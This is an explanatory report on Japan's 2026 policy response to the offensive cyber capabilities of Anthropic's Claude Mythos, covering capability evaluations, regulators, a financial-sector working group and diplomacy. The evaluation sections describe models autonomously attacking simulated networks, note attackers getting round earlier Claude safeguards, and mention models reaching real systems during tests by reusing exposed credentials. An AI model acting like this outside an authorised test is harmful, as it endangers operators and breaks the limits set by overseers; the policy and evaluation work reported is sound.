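# Japan's government response to cyber risks from Claude Mythos

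## Background: software flaws, Claude Mythos and who runs cyber defence in Japan

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos), an AI model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Japan's banks, power companies, railways and local governments run much of the same software as organisations in other countries. Within seven weeks the Japanese government had set up a working group with the financial industry, adopted a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield, and sent requests to operators in several sectors. Some of these requests became mandatory later in the year.

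Much of Japan's response concerns patches, incident reports and lines of authority rather than AI itself. It is hard to follow without knowing some technical terms and roughly what each Japanese office involved does.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or a method that uses such a flaw. All large programs contain mistakes, and most are harmless. The dangerous ones let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it.

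A software flaw usually starts as a programmer's error that goes unnoticed, sometimes for decades. A well-meaning person who finds it reports it privately to the developers, who write and publish a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw). Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch on its own machines. Each organisation remains as exposed as before until it does.

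Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security that is often used to run firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. Anthropic reported it to the maintainers and described it publicly after they had patched it. For flaws that still lacked a patch, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once they are published, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic already had them in April.

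Attackers benefit from two delays in fixing software flaws. The first is between the discovery of a flaw and the release of a patch. If an attacker finds the flaw first, the developers may not even know it exists; specialists call such a flaw a zero-day. The second delay is between the release of a patch and its installation. The patch itself can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what the developers changed.

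坂本 (2026), in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, distinguished flaws that have no patch from flaws that do, because a company can respond quite differently to each. (Sakamoto is a data scientist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Tokyo think tank.) When there is no patch, the company can filter incoming traffic for input aimed at that flaw, disconnect the system from the internet, or switch it off. Otherwise it has to prepare for an attack and endure it. Once a patch exists, the company has to install it everywhere, quickly and without breaking anything.

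Before a company can patch a flaw, it has to know which systems it owns and which of them contain the faulty component, often a piece of open-source code buried inside a supplier's product. Sakamoto recommends using a software bill of materials, in effect a parts list, to find these components. The company then has to decide which systems to patch first, and test the result. Caution about patching is reasonable because a faulty patch in a bank's core system can stop payments, just as an attack can.

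Anthropic warned that AI had sharply cut the cost, effort and skill needed to find and exploit software flaws, work that only a small number of experts could previously do. The Japanese government adopted much the same reasoning in 国家サイバー統括室's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), an alert issued on 18 May by the National Cybersecurity Office and eight ministries and agencies. They expected the time from discovery to exploitation to become extremely short and many flaws to need attention at once. They asked operators to rank vulnerabilities by impact, likelihood of misuse and effect on the business, and to settle in advance who makes the decision.

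The alert gives no figure for "extremely short". Sakamoto suggested that attackers might strike within tens of minutes, but without a measured case to support this. It is easier to accept that attacks will come faster than that they will come within tens of minutes. AI also helps developers find and repair flaws, but hospitals and water utilities then have more patches to install, so faster repairs do little for an operator that already has a backlog.

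### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

Mythos is a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributed its ability in security work to its skill at coding and reasoning, which implies that other companies' models would gain the same ability as they improved. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outside experts soon began to test and dispute this claim.

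Anthropic had no plans to make this model generally available. It wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less risky model in its Claude Opus line.

In the meantime, selected defenders could use Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to search their own products and open-source code for flaws, fix what they found and, as far as they could, share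 what they learned. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) fed into the model and $125 per million that it produced. It gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons learned and the fixes it could disclose.

The scheme depends on defenders using Mythos to look for flaws before anyone hostile has an equally good tool, and Anthropic itself expected such capabilities to spread before long. It also works from the top of the supply chain downwards. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, their users everywhere benefit, provided they install the patch.

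None of Glasswing's eleven named partners is Japanese, and the only government Anthropic reported talking to was that of the United States. A regional bank in Japan could expect a stream of patches from the American companies whose software it used, but it could not use Mythos to look for flaws in programs it had written itself. Japanese organisations did not begin to get access until June. In October Anthropic folded Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers of access for security professionals, and moved the existing members to the tier called Specialized Access.

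### The centre: headquarters, office and minister

The Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters (サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部), a committee of ministers, sets overall policy and adopts the plans that the rest of the government works from. The chief cabinet secretary used to lead it, according to NISC, the government centre that then coordinated cybersecurity, but the prime minister now does. Shigeru Ishiba held the first meeting on 1 July 2025, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters* (2025), and his successor, Sanae Takaichi, was chair by the spring of 2026.

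The National Cybersecurity Office, or NCO (国家サイバー統括室), does the daily work. It replaced NISC in July 2025 and has a larger role. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide to Japanese law by the firm Mori Hamada, the NCO acts as secretariat to the headquarters, monitors government networks for intrusions, audits and advises on their security, and coordinates policy across ministries. The guide classes it as a non-regulatory authority. The NCO can warn banks and gas companies, but a ministry or agency has the power to supervise them.

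The Cabinet Secretariat's organisation chart, 内閣官房 (2026), places the office under a cabinet cyber officer, a post that dates from the same month. Yoichi Iida, who held the post in December 2025, told Bloomberg that small companies were the most exposed, but that he "would not be surprised" to find holes at major ones too. Insurance Journal carried his remarks in *Japan’s Cyber Chief Warns Nation Still Behind on Cybersecurity* (2025).

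Japan also has a minister in charge of cybersecurity, who answers for the policy in cabinet. Hisashi Matsumoto held the post when the government adopted a new national strategy that December, as Adnkronos reported in *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025). Iida, by contrast, is an official.

### The sectors and their ministries

*重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティに係る行動計画* (2022), the critical infrastructure cybersecurity plan from Japan's Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters (サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部), determines which companies the government watches most closely. In the spring of 2026 it covered 15 sectors, which five ministries and agencies oversaw between them.

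| Sector | Operators covered | Overseen by |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | Major telecom companies, terrestrial broadcasters, cable television | Internal Affairs and Communications Ministry |
| Finance | Banks, credit unions, insurers, securities firms, exchanges, clearing bodies, major payment companies | Financial Services Agency (FSA) |
| Aviation | Main scheduled airlines | Transport ministry |
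| Airports | Major airport and terminal companies | Transport ministry |
| Railways | JR companies and major private railways | Transport ministry |
| Electricity | Grid companies and major generators | Economy ministry |
| Gas | Major gas companies | Economy ministry |
| Government and administrative services | Local governments | Internal Affairs and Communications Ministry |
| Medical care | Medical institutions, except small ones | Health ministry |
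| Water | Water suppliers, except small ones | Transport ministry |
| Logistics | Large logistics companies | Transport ministry |
| Chemicals | Major petrochemical companies | Economy ministry |
| Credit cards | Major card companies, payment processors, credit bureaus | Economy ministry |
| Petroleum | Major refiners and distributors | Economy ministry |
| Ports | Major port transport companies and port authorities | Transport ministry |

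The list has changed, so older descriptions of it are partly out of date. NISC's official slides, *我が国のサイバーセキュリティ戦略について* (2022), put water under the health ministry and include no ports sector. By March 2025, the transport ministry (国土交通省) was issuing the water industry's security guideline, *水道分野における情報セキュリティ確保に係る安全ガイドライン* (2025).

Ports joined the list in March 2024, eight months after an attack stopped the container terminal system at Nagoya. Yamashita, then the transport ministry's senior official for cybersecurity, reported in *サイバー安全保障に関する政府の検討状況やサイバーセキュリティに関する国土交通省の取組み* (山下, 2024) that the attack disrupted the loading schedules of 37 ships and the movement of roughly 20,000 containers, and that four Toyota sites in Aichi and Gifu prefectures stopped work.

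The headquarters revised the plan again in June 2025, and Chambers listed the same 15 sectors in March 2026. Postal services became the sixteenth only on 31 July 2026, as the Tokyo lawyers 清水 (Shimizu) and 石川 (Ishikawa) explain in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (2026). They also point to a weakness in the older plan, which described operators by type, with words such as "major", and did not name them individually. The government therefore had no firm list against which to check their progress.

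The table lists local governments as a separate sector. The official term "critical-infrastructure operators" covers them along with companies and the associations companies form, so the May alert went to small towns as well as the largest banks. The Basic Act on Cybersecurity gives companies and local governments slightly different duties. Companies must endeavour to protect their systems on their own initiative and to cooperate with public measures, while local governments are responsible for drawing up and carrying out their own policies.

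In the spring of 2026, Satsuki Katayama was both finance minister and minister of state for financial services. The first post put her in charge of the Ministry of Finance, which handles the budget and taxes, and the second gave her authority over the FSA, which supervises banks, insurers and securities firms. News reports tended to call her the finance minister, but the FSA ran the response to Mythos in the financial sector.

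### How warnings travel

An operator that suffers a cyber incident, or notices signs of one, tells its ministry, and a liaison officer there passes the report to the NCO. The NCO sends warnings to the ministry, which passes them to a body in each sector called a CEPTOAR, usually run by an industry association. The CEPTOAR then passes them to individual companies. In an emergency, the NCO may contact operators directly. The NCO removes details that would identify the source of a report before sharing it, since companies would otherwise have good reason not to report incidents.

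Under the action plan, operators should report when another law already requires it, when an incident seriously affects the public or their services and they think they should share it, or when they otherwise consider sharing appropriate. A chain like this can spread warnings quickly, but the centre may receive incomplete information because the decision to report is largely the operator's own in the last two cases.

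Japan's parliament passed the active cyber defence law, a pair of acts, on 16 May 2025. The law requires designated infrastructure operators to register important computers and report intrusions. It also allows the state to analyse certain communications data and to enter and disable attackers' servers. The main rules on registration and reporting took effect only on 1 October 2026, according to *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026), a guide for listed companies from the law firm Miyake (三宅法律事務所), so the ministries could not yet rely on them in April and May.

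## April 2026: what Mythos was shown to do and how far the danger was disputed

Japanese officials could not try Mythos themselves in April and May 2026, so they had to judge it mainly from two accounts. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic described its own tests of whether the model could find unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Within a week, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of whether Mythos could carry out an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish.

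### Anthropic's own findings

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic spent several weeks using Mythos to search for software vulnerabilities. The team placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, asked Mythos to find a vulnerability, and let it work alone. Mythos read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and reported either a flaw or no finding. The team ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain something serious. Another copy of Mythos then reviewed the reports and removed flaws that were real but trivial.

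Carlini and colleagues mostly published examples of errors in how a program handles memory, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them. Judging how dangerous a confirmed flaw is takes more skill. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before sending them to developers. In the 198 reports for which Carlini and colleagues gave results, the contractors agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. If the remaining reports were as accurate, Anthropic knew of more than a thousand other critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

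So "thousands" was partly an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe reports first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. Outsiders could not check the total either, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic would not describe the rest. It promised to publish the details behind its hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw, which was too late to help anyone in Tokyo that spring. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team (staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities), said that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", a higher count than Anthropic had published, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

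The comparison with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, is better evidence because both models faced the same tasks. Opus 4.6 had already found about 500 unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, Axios reported, but it was poor at turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic tested it on vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, all of which were fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never got past the third of five levels of severity, while Mythos took complete control of ten fully patched programs. In March, defenders could still hope that AI would be better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but Mythos narrowed that gap considerably.

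The searches were also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, software that nearly every major video service relies on, cost about $10,000. Mythos found several vulnerabilities there, including one that reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years, though Carlini and colleagues thought that one would be hard to exploit. They also reported that Mythos found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart but could not write a working exploit for it.

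Their most worrying claim for a bank or a town hall was that unskilled users could get working exploits from Mythos. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it overnight to find a way of taking over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The account gives no success rate, and engineers at an AI company are not typical amateurs. Still, it suggests that a shortage of experts might no longer limit how many exploits are produced.

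### The British evaluation

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave Japanese officials a judgement from outside Anthropic. The institute started with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of the expert-level exercises until April 2025, but Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

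These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across several machines. To test this, UK AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to complete control. It estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. That gap is much smaller than the one in Anthropic's exploit tests, and it looks more like a large advance in a fast trend than a break from it.

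Mythos could not finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network and never properly reached the part that resembled utilities' machinery, so the failure is weak evidence that electricity and water companies are safe from it.

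UK AISI concluded that Mythos could, on its own, attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not "say for sure" whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, because it had not yet tested the model on any. In the tests, staff had told Mythos to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, which also lacked some of the protective software that companies often have, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

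In its alert of 18 May, the National Cybersecurity Office cited the British evaluation to stress the basics: regular security updates, strict access control, careful configuration and thorough log monitoring. Four days later, the FSA's *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026) cited it to say that success against well-defended systems was "not yet established", and concluded that banks should keep working on fundamentals. Both uses are fair, but a bank that considered itself well defended could not take the evaluation as evidence that it was safe.

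The figures were also out of date by then. On 13 May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Both Japanese documents cited only the April evaluation. The new tests used the same networks, so they had the same main limit. But they showed that in about a month Mythos had overcome its failure on Cooling Tower, the one failure that might have reassured a utility.

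### The case that the threat was overstated

Many security specialists thought the excitement went beyond the evidence. ThaiCERT's *Japan’s Financial Sector on Alert Over Mythos, Fears Advanced Vulnerability Discovery Capabilities* (2026), the Thai computer emergency team's summary of an article in the trade publication Dark Reading, gives their main argument, which is that most real attackers use leaked passwords or trick an employee into helping them. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password does not need an unknown vulnerability, let alone a chain of four.

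Experts from two security firms, Proofpoint and Sublime Security, advised banks to strengthen their existing defences, check regularly for vulnerabilities and patch promptly, and not to focus on a single model. Both firms sell protection against malicious email, so they have a commercial reason to stress deception, but their advice is close to what UK AISI and the Japanese government recommended. Other specialists spoke of a "Frankenstein reflex", in which frightened organisations rushed to obtain a powerful tool they might not need or know how to use.

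In Tokyo, Sakamoto also wrote that the essential defences were the same as before, though companies had to change their attitude and move faster. He doubted that Mythos was special and thought it was already less impressive in May than it had been in April. After comparing published test results, he judged that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model that Anthropic's rival OpenAI released about a month after Mythos, was roughly as good.

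He also relayed three criticisms from others without endorsing them. The first was that Anthropic had disclosed little about the thousands of flaws it reported, and perhaps only a few were harmful enough to need a patch. The second was that attackers had already got round the safeguards on earlier Claude models and misused those models. The third was that much of Mythos's apparent skill might come from the surrounding software, which lets a model run programs and try again.

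The last criticism is the weakest, because Carlini and colleagues used the same simple set-up for finding flaws as in their earlier work, so the set-up cannot easily account for what Mythos added. The doubt about the number of serious flaws was harder to answer in May, because the contractors' 198 reviews were the only check on the total, and Anthropic had paid for them. Other models catching up is a reason to worry less about Mythos and more about the models that come after it, as Sakamoto himself concluded.

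Kevin Mandia, a veteran of the American security industry, gave a different reason for calm. He expected fear of US government retaliation to keep hackers from seriously attacking critical infrastructure or cutting off power, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. His argument is about hackers' motives, so better AI does not refute it. But Japan would be relying on another country's threats, and a criminal group seeking a ransom may not weigh them as a foreign government would.

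### Why familiar methods could still do more damage

The best reply to the sceptics accepts most of what they said about methods. It comes from a commentary by NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, on an attack campaign reported by Anthropic in which AI did much of the work under a human operator's supervision. The commentary treats the work after a break-in as more important than better-written phishing emails or automated attacks on internet-facing devices, since attackers had partly automated both before AI. After a break-in, attackers have to move from one machine to the next and keep records good enough for a colleague to take over. That takes experienced people, and their scarcity used to limit how many advanced attacks a group could run. If software can do the same work, the group can run more of them.

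The Last Ones tested something close to this. UK AISI gave Mythos access to a network and measured how far it got. A stolen password can give a real attacker the same starting point. The sceptics' observation about passwords therefore fits the British result fairly well, because an attacker can get in by the old method and use the model for the long, skilled work that follows.

Although Sakamoto doubted that the alarm was justified, he agreed that attackers had the advantage and that many more of them would work faster and at a higher level. He also thought that AI could give someone with little knowledge of security more attacking power than a top hacker. The April results do not support that claim, because a model that succeeds three times in ten on an undefended network is not yet better than the best human attackers, although it would greatly help an unskilled one. The FSA made the more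 modest claim that inexperienced attackers might carry out more sophisticated attacks.

In UK AISI's tests, Mythos kept getting further through a simulated network as the institute let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The writer Drew Breunig concluded that security had become a matter of spending more on the search for flaws than attackers will. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) brought this idea to a wide audience of programmers. The conclusion goes further than the data supports, because UK AISI counted steps completed in the network, not new flaws found per dollar. Finding a flaw is also only half of a defender's job, and Axios noted that flaws are much harder to patch than to find and exploit.

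Anthropic expected defenders to win in the end. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos with fuzzers, programs that feed random input into software until it crashes. Fuzzers are now a standard part of making software safe, though they did help attackers too, and people once feared they would mainly do so. Carlini's team thought AI would go the same way after a period that "may be tumultuous", and that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies released their models carelessly. Most of what the Japanese government asked for in May concerned this transitional period.

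### What later tests and attacks showed

The period of restricted access was short. The law firm Clyde & Co's bulletin *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) noted that by 10 June Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use with additional safeguards. OpenAI's models also improved quickly. The testing company Irregular set them challenges on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

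In December, UK AISI returned to the question it had left open in April, using a tougher simulated network called Zero Energy. It had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way through, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every run they completed, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

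*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, but was slower and cost more. Both models built or repaired tools as they went, which UK AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

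This result is not a reliable forecast for a real bank. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. The institute had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so there is no result for Mythos or its successors. Even so, the statement the FSA relied on in May is now less reassuring, because good configuration alone did not stop the best models of November. Those models have not been tested against people and monitoring tools looking for them. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

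Real attacks changed more slowly than test results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared. It also described a series of accidents over the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most of them got in by basic means, including exposed passwords and other credentials that they reused, which is how the sceptics said people mostly break in. UK AISI also had an incident and paused its riskiest cyber tests until the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

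At the start of November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne's figure shows that the surge in patches Japan had prepared for did happen, but it does not prove Anthropic's count from April, and many of the Linux flaws may have been minor.

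Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's account, which bears out the sceptics on methods. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. As far as the NCSC described, the attackers were not using Mythos. They combined freely available hacking software, written for security testers, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

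The same account supports earlier worries about speed. The new tools worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. They could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, had argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being, because nobody could yet trust automated defences to act alone. His view is gloomier than Anthropic's forecast, though the two differ mainly over how long the bad period will last.

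For now, attackers who work this way are also easy to spot if a security team is watching, because their tools are noisy. The NCSC warned that this might change if the tools' makers began to care about stealth. Until then, monitoring is more useful to a Japanese operator than the results from Zero Energy suggest, because nobody was monitoring there.

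## 22 April to 14 May 2026: the working group of regulators, banks and technology companies

Japan's response began in the financial sector. On 22 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, reporters asked Satsuki Katayama, the minister for both finance and financial services, whether she was about to meet the big banks about it. The press had already reported the meeting, and she saw no reason to deny it. According to the Financial Services Agency (FSA)'s *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), the agency had approached the banks itself because it has to keep the financial system sound and protect customers. Katayama wanted to hear each party's views and go over the discussions already under way in the United States and Europe, but she did not expect to settle anything that week. The Greek finance minister, who chairs the Eurogroup of euro-area finance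 ministers, had recently expressed strong concern to her.

### The meeting of 24 April

Fourteen people met at the FSA's invitation that Friday, and the agency named them in its May newsletter. Katayama came with two senior FSA officials. Bank of Japan governor Kazuo Ueda brought one of his executive directors, and the National Cybersecurity Office sent one official. The presidents of the three "megabanks" (MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank) each brought the executive in charge of cybersecurity. Hiromi Yamaji, chief executive of Japan Exchange Group, which owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange, also brought his cybersecurity executive. No software company, insurer or regional bank attended.

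The megabanks said they fended off many attacks every day and had so far kept ahead of them. They were now collecting information about Mythos, but no bank could work out alone what a far more capable attacker would do to it. Katayama wanted banks to patch vulnerabilities faster after learning of them, and to prepare better for attacks that succeed. She proposed a working group of officials and specialists to continue the discussion, and everyone agreed.

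The FSA's transcript of her remarks that day shows that much else was still undecided. She gave no deadline beyond "the sooner the better" and no schedule of meetings, since another model might appear at any time. No one had decided whether the National Cybersecurity Office or other bodies would share responsibility for a wider plan. She said that for the time being the financial supervisors were simply the ones bringing people together. When a reporter suggested that regional and cooperative banks had the weakest systems, she answered that the FSA supervised them all and could not allow a loss of confidence, but she did not explain how a small bank would get help.

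### Why finance came first

Katayama argued for starting with finance because of how an attack would spread there. Financial institutions' systems are connected and process transactions as they arrive. If a large bank cannot send payments, other banks that were counting on the money may be unable to make their own. Customers who hear about it may then withdraw deposits from banks that were not attacked. Katayama said that trouble in other industries would spread far less, but did not claim that they could do without precautions.

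The FSA's English version describes an attack spilling over "quickly" into markets and confidence, but in Japanese she used the stronger word 直ちに, "immediately", which is how Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* translated it. On 28 May the FSA repeated the argument to Japan's labour banks, but applied it only to the systems that settle payments and trade securities. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because an attack on a bank's marketing database would not stop the markets.

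Reporters also asked exactly what threat Mythos posed. Katayama assumed it would mean prolonged disruption, and pointed out that nearly everyone in Japan has a financial account and that these accounts are linked to public systems. But she did not know where or how the disruption would occur. "It is not hard to imagine, but it has not yet been made concrete," she said. Nobody had reported a breach connected with the model at that point, according to Yamazaki of Reuters.

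The admission does not defeat her argument, but it limits what it can support. Finance was just as interconnected before Mythos, so interconnection explains why a successful attack would be damaging, but not how much more likely one had become. Katayama offered no estimate of that. Without one, there is a good case for measures that help against any attacker, such as patching faster and rehearsing for a breakdown, but a weaker case for measures that are themselves disruptive.

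Her comparison with other industries is also a little unfair to them. She accepted that attacks on logistics companies and manufacturers were serious, but said that they had not caused a loss of confidence in the financial system. Finance will nearly always come first by that measure. An attack that forces a hospital to turn patients away does grave harm without affecting financial markets. Banks also stop working when electricity or telecommunications fail.

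On 2 June she gave further reasons, which the FSA also published. She said that finance depends on cross-border transactions, including many instantaneous ones between Japan and the United States. She added that every country licenses its financial firms, so governments can talk to each other about them, and that criminals who misused such a model would mostly be after money. Licensing may best explain why finance moved first, since the FSA already had supervisory powers over the banks and could call a meeting with the heads of the largest ones within days.

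Her point about crime at least concerns the likelihood of an attack. Fraudulent transfers from bank accounts came to about ¥10.4 billion in 2025, 1.2 times the previous year's total, according to the FSA's *金融分野におけるITレジリエンスに関する分析レポートの概要* (2026), a summary of its July report on computer resilience in finance. But about nine-tenths of that came from phishing, in which thieves trick customers into giving up their passwords and don't need to find an unknown flaw in the bank's software. Sceptics about Mythos had been making much the same point.

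### A "Japanese version of Project Glasswing"

Katayama said the new group could be called "a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for the financial sector". The comparison was loose in April, because the Japanese group had no model to search code for flaws. Its members could still usefully discuss how to handle flaws that others found.

Both were meant to bring together everyone who has to act between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Katayama said on 24 April that the IT industry would have to join, because IT companies distribute the patches and do the necessary processing. Online financial services would also join. She also confirmed that the group would cover AI, attacks and defence in general, not only Mythos.

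On 29 May, after OpenAI had agreed to let some Japanese banks use GPT-5.5-Cyber, Katayama again called the group "a Japanese version of Glasswing", according to the FSA. This time she explained that what the banks learned from such models could be shared with the group, whichever company had made them. Vendors would spread some of that knowledge anyway, since a company that repairs one major bank's system usually works for others too. She was less sure about hospitals and power companies, which did not have the same relationships of trust with the AI developers. The group might therefore help a small bank that shares a vendor with a large one, but its value to a waterworks was doubtful.

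On 24 April a reporter asked her whether the group would concentrate on limiting the use of AI, and she replied that nobody had decided this. Anthropic was limiting access for now, she said, but a future model might be open to everyone, as the Linux operating system is. Another finance minister had raised the idea of limits with her, and she doubted they were possible. She added that models this capable might also be good at defence, and thought that American and European authorities had not reached a conclusion either.

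Her doubt has held up well, since some of the attackers seen in Britain that autumn used open models, which limits on access to Mythos do not affect. The FSA recorded that by 24 June Katayama had settled on a mixed approach, in which developers would publish some technologies openly and offer others as protected services. Finance in the G7 and friendly countries would be among the areas to protect. This approach addresses who should get the strongest models but does little to limit the spread of others, and she acknowledged that open models from China might bring a risk of misuse.

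### The G7, the G20 and Scott Bessent

When Katayama called Mythos "a threat that is already upon us", she cited recent discussions at the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Ueda had heard the same discussions and said central bank governors were also talking about Mythos. The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, was keen to take up the issue. Katayama published little about what anyone had said, so it is unclear whether her counterparts had evidence beyond Anthropic's announcement and the British tests.

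Cyber threats from AI seem to have risen quickly on the official agenda. Katayama met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, for about 20 minutes in Washington on 15 April. The Ministry of Finance's *Japan-U.S. Finance Ministerial Meeting (April 15, 2026)* (2026) lists oil and financial markets as topics and does not mention AI, though such notices are short and may leave things out. Bessent came to Tokyo four weeks later, and the ministry's *Japan-U.S. Finance Ministerial Meeting (May 12, 2026)* (2026) lists cyber threats from AI alongside exchange rates and critical minerals.

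Katayama and Bessent had dinner for about two hours on 11 May and met again for 35 minutes the next morning. Katayama told him that allies should respond together, and he agreed. Minutes afterwards she told reporters that the US Treasury had made considerable progress over the previous two weeks in developing "protocols" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which she did not describe. She said Washington was moving towards sharing what it had learned from the companies, and she expected the working group to benefit. The FSA's record of the briefing does not mention a promise of access to Mythos. According to the FSA, she disclosed on 22 May that Bessent had told her directly that the Japanese government and financial sector would get access within about two weeks. Access came in June.

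Katayama and Bessent were also thinking about China. Katayama said that China could catch up within six months or a year, and that Western partners had to keep unfriendly actors from using such technology as a weapon. This is hard to reconcile with her doubt that restrictions were possible. If China's developers were only a year behind, limits on American models could do little more than allow time for patching.

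Some of her descriptions of the technology were less precise than the published test results. On 12 May she spoke of models that find vulnerabilities "almost instantly", whereas Anthropic had reported overnight searches and thousands of runs. In Paris a week later she said the models could detect vulnerabilities "with a probability exceeding 70 percent". She may have been thinking of Mythos's success rate in the British institute's expert-level exercises, but that rate does not measure the share of flaws the model would find in a bank's software.

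The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on 18 and 19 May. They discussed frontier AI in depth at a closed lunch, under rules that barred Katayama from reporting who had said what. According to the FSA, she argued for access to the models among like-minded countries and a united response to any attack, and wanted decisions in time for the leaders' summit at Evian in June. She said no country was particularly negative about access.

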